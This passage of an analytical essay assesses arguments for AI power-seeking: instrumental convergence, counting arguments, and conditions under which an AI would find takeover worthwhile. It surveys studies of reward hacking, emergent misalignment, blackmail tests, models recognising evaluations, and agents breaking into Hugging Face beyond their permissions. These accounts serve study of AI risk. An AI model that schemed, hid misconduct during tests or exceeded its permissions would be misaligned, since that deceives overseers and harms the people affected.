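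Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the last, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is strong enough to support Carlsmith's argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

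That example shows that someone won't necessarily seize power just because it would be useful to them. But Thorstad holds back because he cares about other people, and an AI might not care about them. To show that a catastrophe is likely, pessimists have to show that developers will probably build an AI that doesn't care enough about people, and the usefulness of power is not evidence that they will.

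Thorstad objects more specifically that Turner and colleagues prove results only about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and then conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. An AI could want to be in the best position to achieve its goals even if its goal were to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if we assume very little about an AI's designers, we can infer only that it will tend to keep its options open, preserve its goals and leave less to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

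The best reply starts from Tarsney's point about near-absolute power. By his definition, one person's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But an AI that wants an outcome people would resist can't be nearly certain of getting it while they can stop it, so it can gain that certainty only by taking power from them. This reply works only for an AI that has a serious conflict with us and a real chance of winning. Those are the AIs that pessimists fear, but the theorems don't establish how common they would be.

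### Dreamland and rearranged values

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad adds an objection to how the theorems count end states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the small example now has twelve end states. If we draw all their values independently, the probability that the best one is in Dreamland is 9/12. By the same reasoning that had the AI avoiding shutdown three times in four, it would now enter Dreamland three times in four, and we could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland.

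Nobody should believe that. The obvious reply is that an AI that wants paperclips would value the nine states about equally, since none of them contains paperclips, so we shouldn't have drawn their values independently. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the method, because if we need to know what an AI cares about before we can count its options, we are no longer predicting its conduct from ignorance. He is right about arguments that count states, but Tarsney's argument about survival doesn't count them, and an AI counting sheep has no more influence on the outside world than one that is switched off.

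Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about the agent. He would help an old lady across the road and would hate to rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before.

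The best answer is that we know much more about how philosophers turn out than about how superintelligences will. Nobody has trained a superintelligence, and for all we know one could have any of the values that Turner and colleagues' rearrangements represent. This ignorance is a fair reason to take the bad rearrangements seriously. But it doesn't make all the rearrangements equally likely, so it doesn't justify using three in four as the probability that a real AI would resist shutdown.

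### What designers and moral understanding might change

The theorems also assume very little about what designers will do. Thorstad illustrates this with an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), in which an AI moves resources between regions of a universe. In one version, the regions are made of bits, and the AI gains energy by scrambling some bits and spends it on setting others to 1. It weights each region by how much it cares about the 1s there. If the region where humans live has a low weight, the AI will strip it to improve the others. Thorstad observes that designers could give the human region a high weight, and the AI would then bring resources to us from elsewhere.

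But developers can't set such a weight by hand in a trained network, and a high weight might not help us much. An AI that cared a great deal about our region would fill it with 1s, because it values 1s, not what the people living there want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore say the AI wouldn't leave us alone at any weight. We would need an AI that cared about us, and the model doesn't show whether developers could produce one.

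Thorstad also objects that these models describe an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, and he says that anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack moral understanding or motivation has to argue for it. The agent need not lack moral understanding, since Dung's paperclip maker could explain why killing is wrong. But Thorstad is right that someone has to argue that it would lack moral motivation. The theorems assume agents that aren't moved by morality, so they can't be evidence that real AIs will be like that.

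### How badly wrong an AI's goals would have to be

Many people who expect AIs to seek power argue, without relying on theorems, that developers will probably release AIs with goals people didn't intend, and that such AIs will pursue power to a catastrophic extent. Thorstad replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that unintended goals include harmless ones, such as caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that disempowerment hardly matters to it in comparison.

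The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described an AI that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and, within weeks, gives every human several tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this as evidence that a language model understands what people mean by such an instruction, even when they phrase it badly.

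The answer is good evidence of understanding but weak evidence of how GPT-4o would act, because it had no means of giving anyone a tumour. The tractor experiment showed that a model can explain why an act is wrong and still do it under different instructions.

Pessimists can also reply that how bad an AI's goals must be before it would take over depends on how hard taking over would be. An AI that expected a long and dangerous struggle would have to want the result very much. An AI that could take over without effort or risk would do so even if it only slightly preferred the result after weighing its drawbacks. The green-tea AI would still leave us in charge, because it shares our other values and would count our loss of control as a serious harm. But the more powerful an AI is, the weaker Thorstad's requirement that its goals be extremely bad becomes.

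### Counting arguments

A simpler argument also reaches a pessimistic conclusion from ignorance. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives its general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless training strongly favours those goals, the AI will probably want something that kills us.

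The argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, even when our evidence about AI stays the same. If we list only "kind" and "not kind", the probability that an AI is kind is one half. If we list "kind", "indifferent" and "hostile", it falls to one third. If we list a million goals, ten of them kind, it falls to one in 100,000.

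We can't pick the longest list of goals as the most accurate, because any list can be made longer. We can divide the goal of making paperclips by the colour of the paperclips, and the goal of helping people by which trees the AI would also like to plant. By choosing which goals to divide, we can make kind goals as large or small a share of the list as we like.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise Carlsmith's counting argument about scheming, which means behaving well during training to gain power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal would give it a reason to behave well for now, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards. That would mean there are "more" schemers that would do well in training and that, other things being equal,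 we should expect training to produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Researchers used 992 examples to train a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the problems the network hadn't seen has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those ways gets even half the answers right. If training picked one at random, the network would almost never learn to add. Yet such networks do learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

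Researchers have deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often very similar to those of networks produced by ordinary training, which do well on new examples.

This is a convincing case against treating training as a random draw, but it is less reassuring about scheming than it looks. Researchers can test whether a network has learned to add by giving it new problems, and change their methods if it fails, but they can't safely test whether an AI would take over the world by giving it a real opportunity. One reader also objected that networks learn well today because people worked hard to make them do so, which is no reason to expect an unsolved problem to be solved without similar work.

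Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has the kind of goals the argument depends on. They think that when we say an AI has a goal, we are only summarising how it behaves, whereas people who worry about scheming sometimes imagine a planning engine with a slot for a goal, into which training could put anything. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests plans for an operation and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through more and more plans, it would find ones that exploited flaws in the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre continually and never operate, but it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

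That would be bad for the patients, but the system wouldn't be plotting against them. The example is a good reason not to assume that every system with an internal scoring rule is a scheming planner. It is less relevant to an AI that developers have trained to run long projects, because such an AI has to find plans that work in the world and can't succeed just by fooling a program.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relied more on what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He argues that a model could, it seems, become a schemer in many ways and still earn high rewards, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that people could have made the same argument about networks that can't add.

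They could have, and they would have been right to take the possibility seriously before anyone had trained such a network. Carlsmith's hazy argument is a reasonable place to start when we know very little about what training produces. But we can't use it to estimate how likely scheming is, and we should give it less weight as researchers learn more about what training does.

### When taking over would be worth it

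Carlsmith also describes conditions an AI would have to meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. It would have to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them. It would also have to consider taking over as an option, which people doing everyday errands usually don't. It would have to care about what happens in the world, far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful. Finally, it would have to prefer its best plan for taking over to its best peaceful alternative.

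Whether a takeover is worthwhile for an AI can depend greatly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it gets one unit of what it wants every month if it cooperates. If it takes over, it gets nothing for a year and *x* units a month after that. If it cares about each month 1% less than the one before, a takeover certain to succeed is worthwhile if *x* is more than about 1.13. If it cares about each month half as much as the one before, *x* has to be more than 4,096. An AI that cared only about the next five minutes would have no use for a takeover that took longer than that.

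Whether an AI would prefer to attempt a takeover also depends on its chance of success, *p*. Let *b* be the value it places on its best peaceful option, *s* the value of a successful takeover, *f* the value of a failed one, and *c* how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. It will prefer to try when *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* is greater than *b*, which means that *p* must be greater than (*b* + *c* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

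Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the AI has no objection to lying or killing. If it can get 0.9 by cooperating, it will try to take over only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can get only 0.1 by cooperating, any chance above 10% is enough. Now suppose it dislikes lying and killing enough to make *c* equal to 0.2. If it can get 0.9 by cooperating, it will not try to take over even if it is certain to succeed.

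An AI that wants 32 paperclips has less reason to conquer the universe than it first appears. If it is already 99.9% sure that it has made them, using more resources to check can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1% chance that people would defeat it and destroy its paperclips would outweigh that gain. Bostrom says that such an AI could seek unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant downside, but that condition is hard to meet when other agents can fight the AI.

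Many arguments for catastrophe concern an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure, and if it dislikes lying, it can probably find a way to take over without lying. When a takeover would be difficult, whether the AI would attempt one depends much more on what it wants, what it refuses to do and what it can get by cooperating.

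We can predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its final goal. If it plans well, cares about the fairly distant future and doesn't mind disobeying an order to shut down, it will usually have a reason to avoid destruction, to learn useful things and to keep resources it could use later. We can expect it to do these things when they interfere little with its other aims. To predict that it would attack humanity, we would also have to assume that its goals conflict with ours, that it has little objection to harming us, and that it thinks its chance of success is high enough.

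An AI's chance of taking over could change while its character stayed the same. Suppose an AI doesn't mind harming people, and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation at 0.6. It would cooperate while it thought it had a 50% chance of succeeding, and turn on us if it thought that chance had risen to 70%. Until then, it might behave just like an AI that cared about us.

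## What the conduct of present AI systems shows

Good conduct by today's models is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI might cooperate only until it expected to win. But people who disagree about superintelligence also make different predictions about today's models, and we can check some of those predictions.

### What each view would lead us to expect

If intelligence makes a mind moral, models should treat people better as they become more capable, even when their developers were aiming at something else. A little training on an unrelated task shouldn't undo that improvement.

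If indifference is the default, models should behave well where training has rewarded good behavior or where they are copying decent people, and should tend to ignore our interests when these interests get in the way of a task. On Byrnes's view, their behavior should also get worse as developers rely less on imitation and more on reinforcement learning.

If an AI can be kind without moral facts, its conduct should depend heavily on what it learned from and how its developers shaped its character. Some models should also behave well even when they gain nothing by it.

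People who decline to predict an AI's conduct expect surprises. This expectation is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it. But it would look wrong if a simple rule, such as "more capable models cooperate more", kept correctly predicting how new models behave.

### Cooperation and giving

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games from experimental economics. The prisoner's dilemma ran for ten rounds, a length known in advance. The instructions labelled the options with letters, such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence the models' choices.

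The models were about equally good at coordinating with other players and at working out what an opponent would do. But they cooperated at very different rates, from 1.5% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas that last a single round. OpenAI's smaller models became less cooperative over several generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A general rule about progress and cooperation based on one company's models would therefore have been wrong about the other's.

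Which company had trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. This fits the view that an AI's character depends on its training, and counts against the idea that intelligence alone makes a machine considerate.

The last round is the most informative, because the opponent can no longer retaliate. A player who wants only points should defect in it. Since both players know this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Someone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have thought both models fairly cooperative and had little warning that Gemini would always defect in the tenth.

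Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that the model may simply not have applied the reasoning about last rounds. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. The most capable models played only against programs with fixed strategies, and only once in each condition. Their points were worth nothing, and no program suffered by losing, so we can't infer much about how these models would treat a person when something valuable was at stake.

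Models that learn from human writing can still play games differently from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) looked at a game in which each player can contribute to a common fund. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but by the last round none did. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model either cooperated far more than people or never cooperated. A model may have learned how people begin dealing with each other but lack whatever shapes how they continue.

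More reasoning can also make models less generous. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a similar game for four players, in which the experimenters double the common fund and divide it equally. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so they always end up with more by keeping everything, although the group does best if everyone contributes. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed in 20. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o think through the decision in 15 steps, its contribution rate fell to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points, and groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932.

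These results count against the expectation that better reasoning will make an AI more moral. They don't show that reasoning always makes an AI selfish, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed almost as often with extended reasoning (93 trials) as without it (99). In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% or 40% of the time whether or not it reasoned first. The o1 model may also have treated the game as a puzzle about maximising points, which is reasonable for a game with no people in it.

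A single word in the instructions can change how much a model gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 units of money to divide with an anonymous stranger. The model gave away 46.4% on average, while people in such experiments give about 28%. When the instructions described it as selfish, it gave 22.1%. In Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas, the same small model sometimes took actions it had judged wrong.

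Zhang and colleagues then identified patterns of activity inside the model that differed between its generous and selfish choices, and strengthened or reversed them. In a separate game about trusting a partner with an investment, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when the researchers pushed it towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed it towards selfishness, yet its answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed. Three puzzles are a very limited test of intelligence, but the result suggests that researchers can adjust a model's generosity without affecting its ability to reason, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

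### Why correct answers don't reveal goals

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) think the evidence in *SciFi-Benchmark* points the other way. They had a language model recall decisions that robots and AIs face in 824 works of science fiction and popular science, and turn these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people labelled some of the answers as desirable or undesirable, and the main results concern 189 on which all three agreed.

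Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the people on 79.4% of these answers, whereas the machines in the stories made choices the people approved of only 21.2% of the time. Gemini's agreement rose to 95.8% when its instructions included an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. When asked about a machine that could turn people into paperclips, Gemini rejected the idea and preferred options such as asking its creators for guidance. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that general intelligence naturally brings common sense. In their view, an AI that badly misunderstood its instructions would be unlikely to become broadly powerful, which makes the paperclip story improbable and challenges the orthogonality thesis.

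A very capable AI would probably understand what people meant, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply otherwise. Dung's imaginary paperclip maker understands that killing is wrong but kills everyone anyway.

Another result from Sermanet and colleagues supports the thesis. When they instructed Gemini to reverse its understanding of good and bad, its agreement with people fell to 23.3%. A model that had lost its moral knowledge and was guessing would have scored about 50%, so Gemini must have used that knowledge to pick the wrong answer about three times in four. One instruction reversed its judgements while its intelligence stayed the same. Developers can do something about this, but it took a set of rules more than 300,000 characters long to bring agreement back up to 92.3%.

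A model may give the right answer to a moral question because it cares about the people in the story, because it has learned that raters like such answers, or because it is continuing the text as a decent person would. We can tell these explanations apart only in a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. The tractor experiment came close to providing one, because once the instructions stopped mentioning morality, only a model that cared about animals had a reason to go round them. Asking a model whether to turn people into paperclips doesn't help, since all three explanations lead to the same answer.

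### Bad training in one area

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that this happened in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of those from the more recent GPT-4.1.

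In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on bad advice can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and tested each copy with 44 questions. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers showed no such change.

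They got a similar result with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is only a number and contains no description of how a villain behaves, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had some representation of one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such representations to stories about villains in human writing, though here too, training models on those stories didn't reliably make them malicious.

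Training on wrong answers about cars led GPT-4o to recommend crimes such as bank robbery to people who asked for help. Those answers gave it no reason to think better of robbery, so if it had been decent because it was intelligent enough to see what was right, the training shouldn't have affected its decency. Nor does the usual picture of an indifferent AI fit, because a machine that cared only about its task would have no reason to recommend crime. The result fits best with the idea that a model learns characters from human writing and that training selects among them.

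The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with only 200 harmless examples. This helps developers who notice the problem, but it may also mean that a small amount of careless training can damage a model's good character.

### Models that learn to cheat

Developers would rarely train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they often reward cheating by accident. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program exit before the tests can check it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

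Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with hints about how to cheat and faulty tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time. They then put these models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm. The firm will expand the model's role if it catches one more human manager breaking the rules, and the model has an opportunity to invent the violation.

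Researchers combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Across five training runs, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned to. This supports Amodei's report that Claude behaved better after Anthropic gave it permission to cheat.

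Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model that cheating was harmless before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse in every run than the models that had never seen the documents, although anyone relying on its stated opinions would have expected it to do better.

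Other researchers have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, taught openly available models to cheat and found low rates of misalignment, with fairly wide margins of error. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that cheated without becoming badly misaligned. Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice.

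These results partly support Byrnes, because rewards for success can teach a model to deceive people as well as to complete tasks. But he expects reinforcement learning to make a system ruthless because ruthlessness is effective. If that were the whole explanation, permission to cheat shouldn't have helped, since the model cheated just as successfully with permission as without it. What it learned seems to have depended also on whether cheating counted as wrong in that setting. That is more like how a person's character can suffer from doing something he believes is wrong.

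### Tests that tempt models to do harm

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" (June 2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email and files, and put them in situations where they could blackmail an executive or leak the company's secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists blackmail and attempts at self-preservation among the behaviours that researchers have observed in controlled experiments under specific circumstances.

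Omohundro and Bostrom would lead us to expect such behaviour from an agent with something to protect. But a scenario with a threat, a compromising secret and an email account resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers may be continuing the story. If so, the experiment is poor evidence that models want to survive in general, although the same behaviour would still harm a real executive.

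Later models may have improved. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat both scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak secrets, and in the blackmail scenario the models mostly refused, hedged, or ran out of space while apparently refusing. Developers might have made these models more trustworthy, or only taught them to recognise these two famous scenarios. The study concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

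### Whether models fail consistently

Pessimists are most worried about an AI that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in that way or just behave erratically. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose answers are right on average but scattered scores 1.

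Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and two reasoning models from OpenAI on tasks ranging from science questions to programming and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. They conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

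This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a more capable AI will act more like a single-minded planner. But an AI can behave inconsistently between attempts and still pursue a goal within one of them. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other run carries out a careful plan to sabotage its developers. If we count good behaviour as 0 and sabotage as 1, its average error is 0.01. The squared bias is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the variance is 0.0099, so 99% of the error comes from variance. By this measure the model would seem almost completely incoherent, even though its sabotage was purposeful. If the AI were powerful enough, one such act might be enough to cause serious harm.

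The tasks also had correct answers, and training had given the models no obvious incentive to give wrong ones. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors may come to dominate as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about that case, so the study challenges their account of how an AI behaves more than their claim that training will give it the wrong aims.

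### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an account of the attack in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers.

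No experimenter had planned this break-in as a test of the agents' character, so nobody can dismiss it as the agents completing a story written for them. It fits the expectation that agents under pressure to score well will disregard other people's property if it is in the way. The agents did real harm out of curiosity about a scoring system, without any ambition to rule the world. Railton thought an intelligent agent would have to be good at cooperating, but these agents cooperated very well with one another and still harmed Hugging Face.

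In tests the same month, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). At that rate, an agent cannot be relied on to stay within its permissions, but someone who had watched only a few runs could easily have missed the problem.

There is also evidence that developers can correct such faults, possibly with help from AI. In an August 2026 study, AI systems working as researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This makes it harder to argue that flaws in a model's conduct are bound to last. However, mitigating a failure may not remove it entirely, and researchers can target only the failures they know about.

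### What tests can't tell us

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that models can now often detect this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) says that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in public use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an AI is kind if bad AIs can tell when they are being tested. Suppose, for example, that half of all AIs are kind and the other half misbehave whenever they think it is safe. If a test catches 80% of the bad ones and every kind one passes, an AI that passes has an 83% chance of being kind. Now suppose the bad ones recognise nine tests out of ten and behave well in those. The test then catches only 8% of them, and passing it raises the chance that an AI is kind from 50% to just 52%.

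Rare misconduct is hard to find even in models that don't detect that they are being tested. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs, independently each time, has about a 37% chance of passing a thousand tests without misbehaving. If people then used it a million times, it would misbehave about a thousand times.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including deception and self-preservation. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards a danger but has serious limitations. This rating doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and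 colleagues think it may be impossible to obtain such grounds responsibly, because a fully realistic test might let the AI escape.

They also point out that their sample probably exaggerates the evidence of danger, because influential studies tend to report striking results. But the sample covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and later ones are more capable.

A superintelligence may differ in kind from all these models. It might get most of its abilities from a different sort of training, and it would have opportunities that no present model has had. For instance, no model has had a real chance to take over the world, so we have no record of how one would respond to such a chance. Present models are probably a better guide to what is possible in a superintelligence than to how often it would happen. For example, we now know that training can give a capable, general-purpose system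 a bad character without making it stupid. The 20% figure for GPT-4o, by contrast, was already out of date for GPT-4.1.

### How earlier predictions have fared

People who wrote about advanced AI before 2015 had no modern language models to observe, so they had to reason from first principles. Several of their ideas have held up fairly well as descriptions of what could happen. They were worse at predicting how developers would build AI, and many of the surprises came from how it was built, as Amodei's criticism of such reasoning would suggest. Most of their predictions concern systems more capable than any that exist, so the verdicts below are provisional.

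| Prediction | How it has fared so far | What it failed to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro (2008): advanced AIs of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, unless something counteracts this. | Partly supported. Some models have tried to preserve themselves, but only in particular experimental situations. | Models would read stories about scheming machines, which makes it hard to tell a plan from a performance. |
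| Chalmers (2010), on Kant's view: as machines become more rational, they will become morally better. | Poorly supported. Li and Shirado found that reasoning often reduced cooperation, and Affonso found no general trend. | Models could discuss morality well and still act against their own judgements. |
| Bostrom (2012): more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. | Supported on a small scale, since brief training can make a capable model malicious. Nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence. | Traits would come in bundles, so that teaching a model to write unsafe code could also make it hostile to people. |
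| Bostrom (2012): a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, will be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. | Wrong so far for language models, which pick up something like human attitudes early in training. | Developers would build general-purpose AI by having it imitate human writing. |
| Bostrom (2012): more intelligent agents will be more likely to notice their instrumental reasons, which will make some of their conduct easier to predict. | Unclear. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. | The same model could behave very differently each time someone ran it. |
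| Bostrom (2014): an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn against people once it is strong enough to win. | Partly supported. Models often recognise tests, and some behave differently in them. None has yet been strong enough to test the rest. | Warning signs would appear while models were still weak, sometimes in written reasoning that people could read. |

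## What uncertainty about an AI's character permits

Governments and companies have to decide whether to build more powerful AI before anyone knows how it would treat people. In 2016 Yudkowsky set out his reasons for worry, one of which was that AIs are "not automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan replied that this was true but a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature is automatically nice, and humans certainly aren't. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a different premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

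Dogs aren't automatically gentle with children, which is a reason to train and watch a dog but not, by itself, a reason to give it away. Similarly, if AIs aren't automatically nice, developers can't skip safety work just because their AI is intelligent. But to justify not building it at all, someone has to show that it is likely enough to be dangerous, and the orthogonality thesis can't show that.

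Caplan found his own premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, which scared him no more than un-nice governments already did. One reader pointed out that he had also agreed that a paperclip maker would harm people without hating them, which suggests that someone could build a dangerous AI by accident. Another said that every large computer program has had bugs. These are good objections, but Caplan also doubted that AIs would rapidly become far more capable than people, so anyone who expects that has less reason to share his calm.

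### A bet on an unknown character

Whether a chance of harm is too high depends on what we could gain and lose. Suppose that building an AI brings a gain of *b* if it turns out to be good and a loss of *L* if it turns out to be harmful, and that not building it brings neither. If *p* is the chance that it is harmful, the expected value of building it is

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*

The expected value of building the AI is positive only if *p*, the chance of harm, is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). If the benefit *b* is 10 and the loss *L* is 100, the limit is 10/110, or about 9%. At a 5% chance of harm, the expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. At 20% it is 8 − 20 = −12, even though the AI would probably be good.

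Someone who argues that an AI will probably treat us well may therefore be right without having justified building it. The same is true of someone who hopes that moral facts will protect us. Suppose someone puts the chance of harm at 20% without this protection and, as in the earlier illustration, gives the protection a 13% chance of working. The chance of harm then falls to 0.2 × 0.87 = 17.4%, still almost twice the limit. The protection would need about a 55% chance of working to make building the AI worthwhile.

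### The value of waiting

Suppose we could also wait, learn for certain whether the AI was good, and build it only if it was. At a 5% chance of harm, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus any loss from the delay. Building now is worth 4.5, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 5. At a 50% chance of harm, we wouldn't build the AI without more information, but waiting would still be worth up to 5, because half the time we would learn that the AI was good and gain 10.

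All this assumes that waiting reveals the AI's character. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that observing a model in a laboratory is unlikely to make anyone certain how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose the delay only lets us run a test that every good AI passes and that catches 80% of harmful ones. At a 5% chance of harm, building the AI only if it passes is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so we should accept a delay that loses us less than 4. If harmful AIs usually recognise the test and it catches only 8% of them, the same policy is worth 9.5 − 4.6 = 4.9, and we should reject any delay that loses us more than 0.4.

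The quality of the test matters even more when the risk is high. At a 20% chance of harm, the better test turns an expected loss of 12 into an expected gain of 4, before we subtract the loss from the delay. With the weaker test, we would still lose 10.4 on average by building an AI whenever it passed, so we shouldn't build it even if it passes.

### When nobody knows the odds

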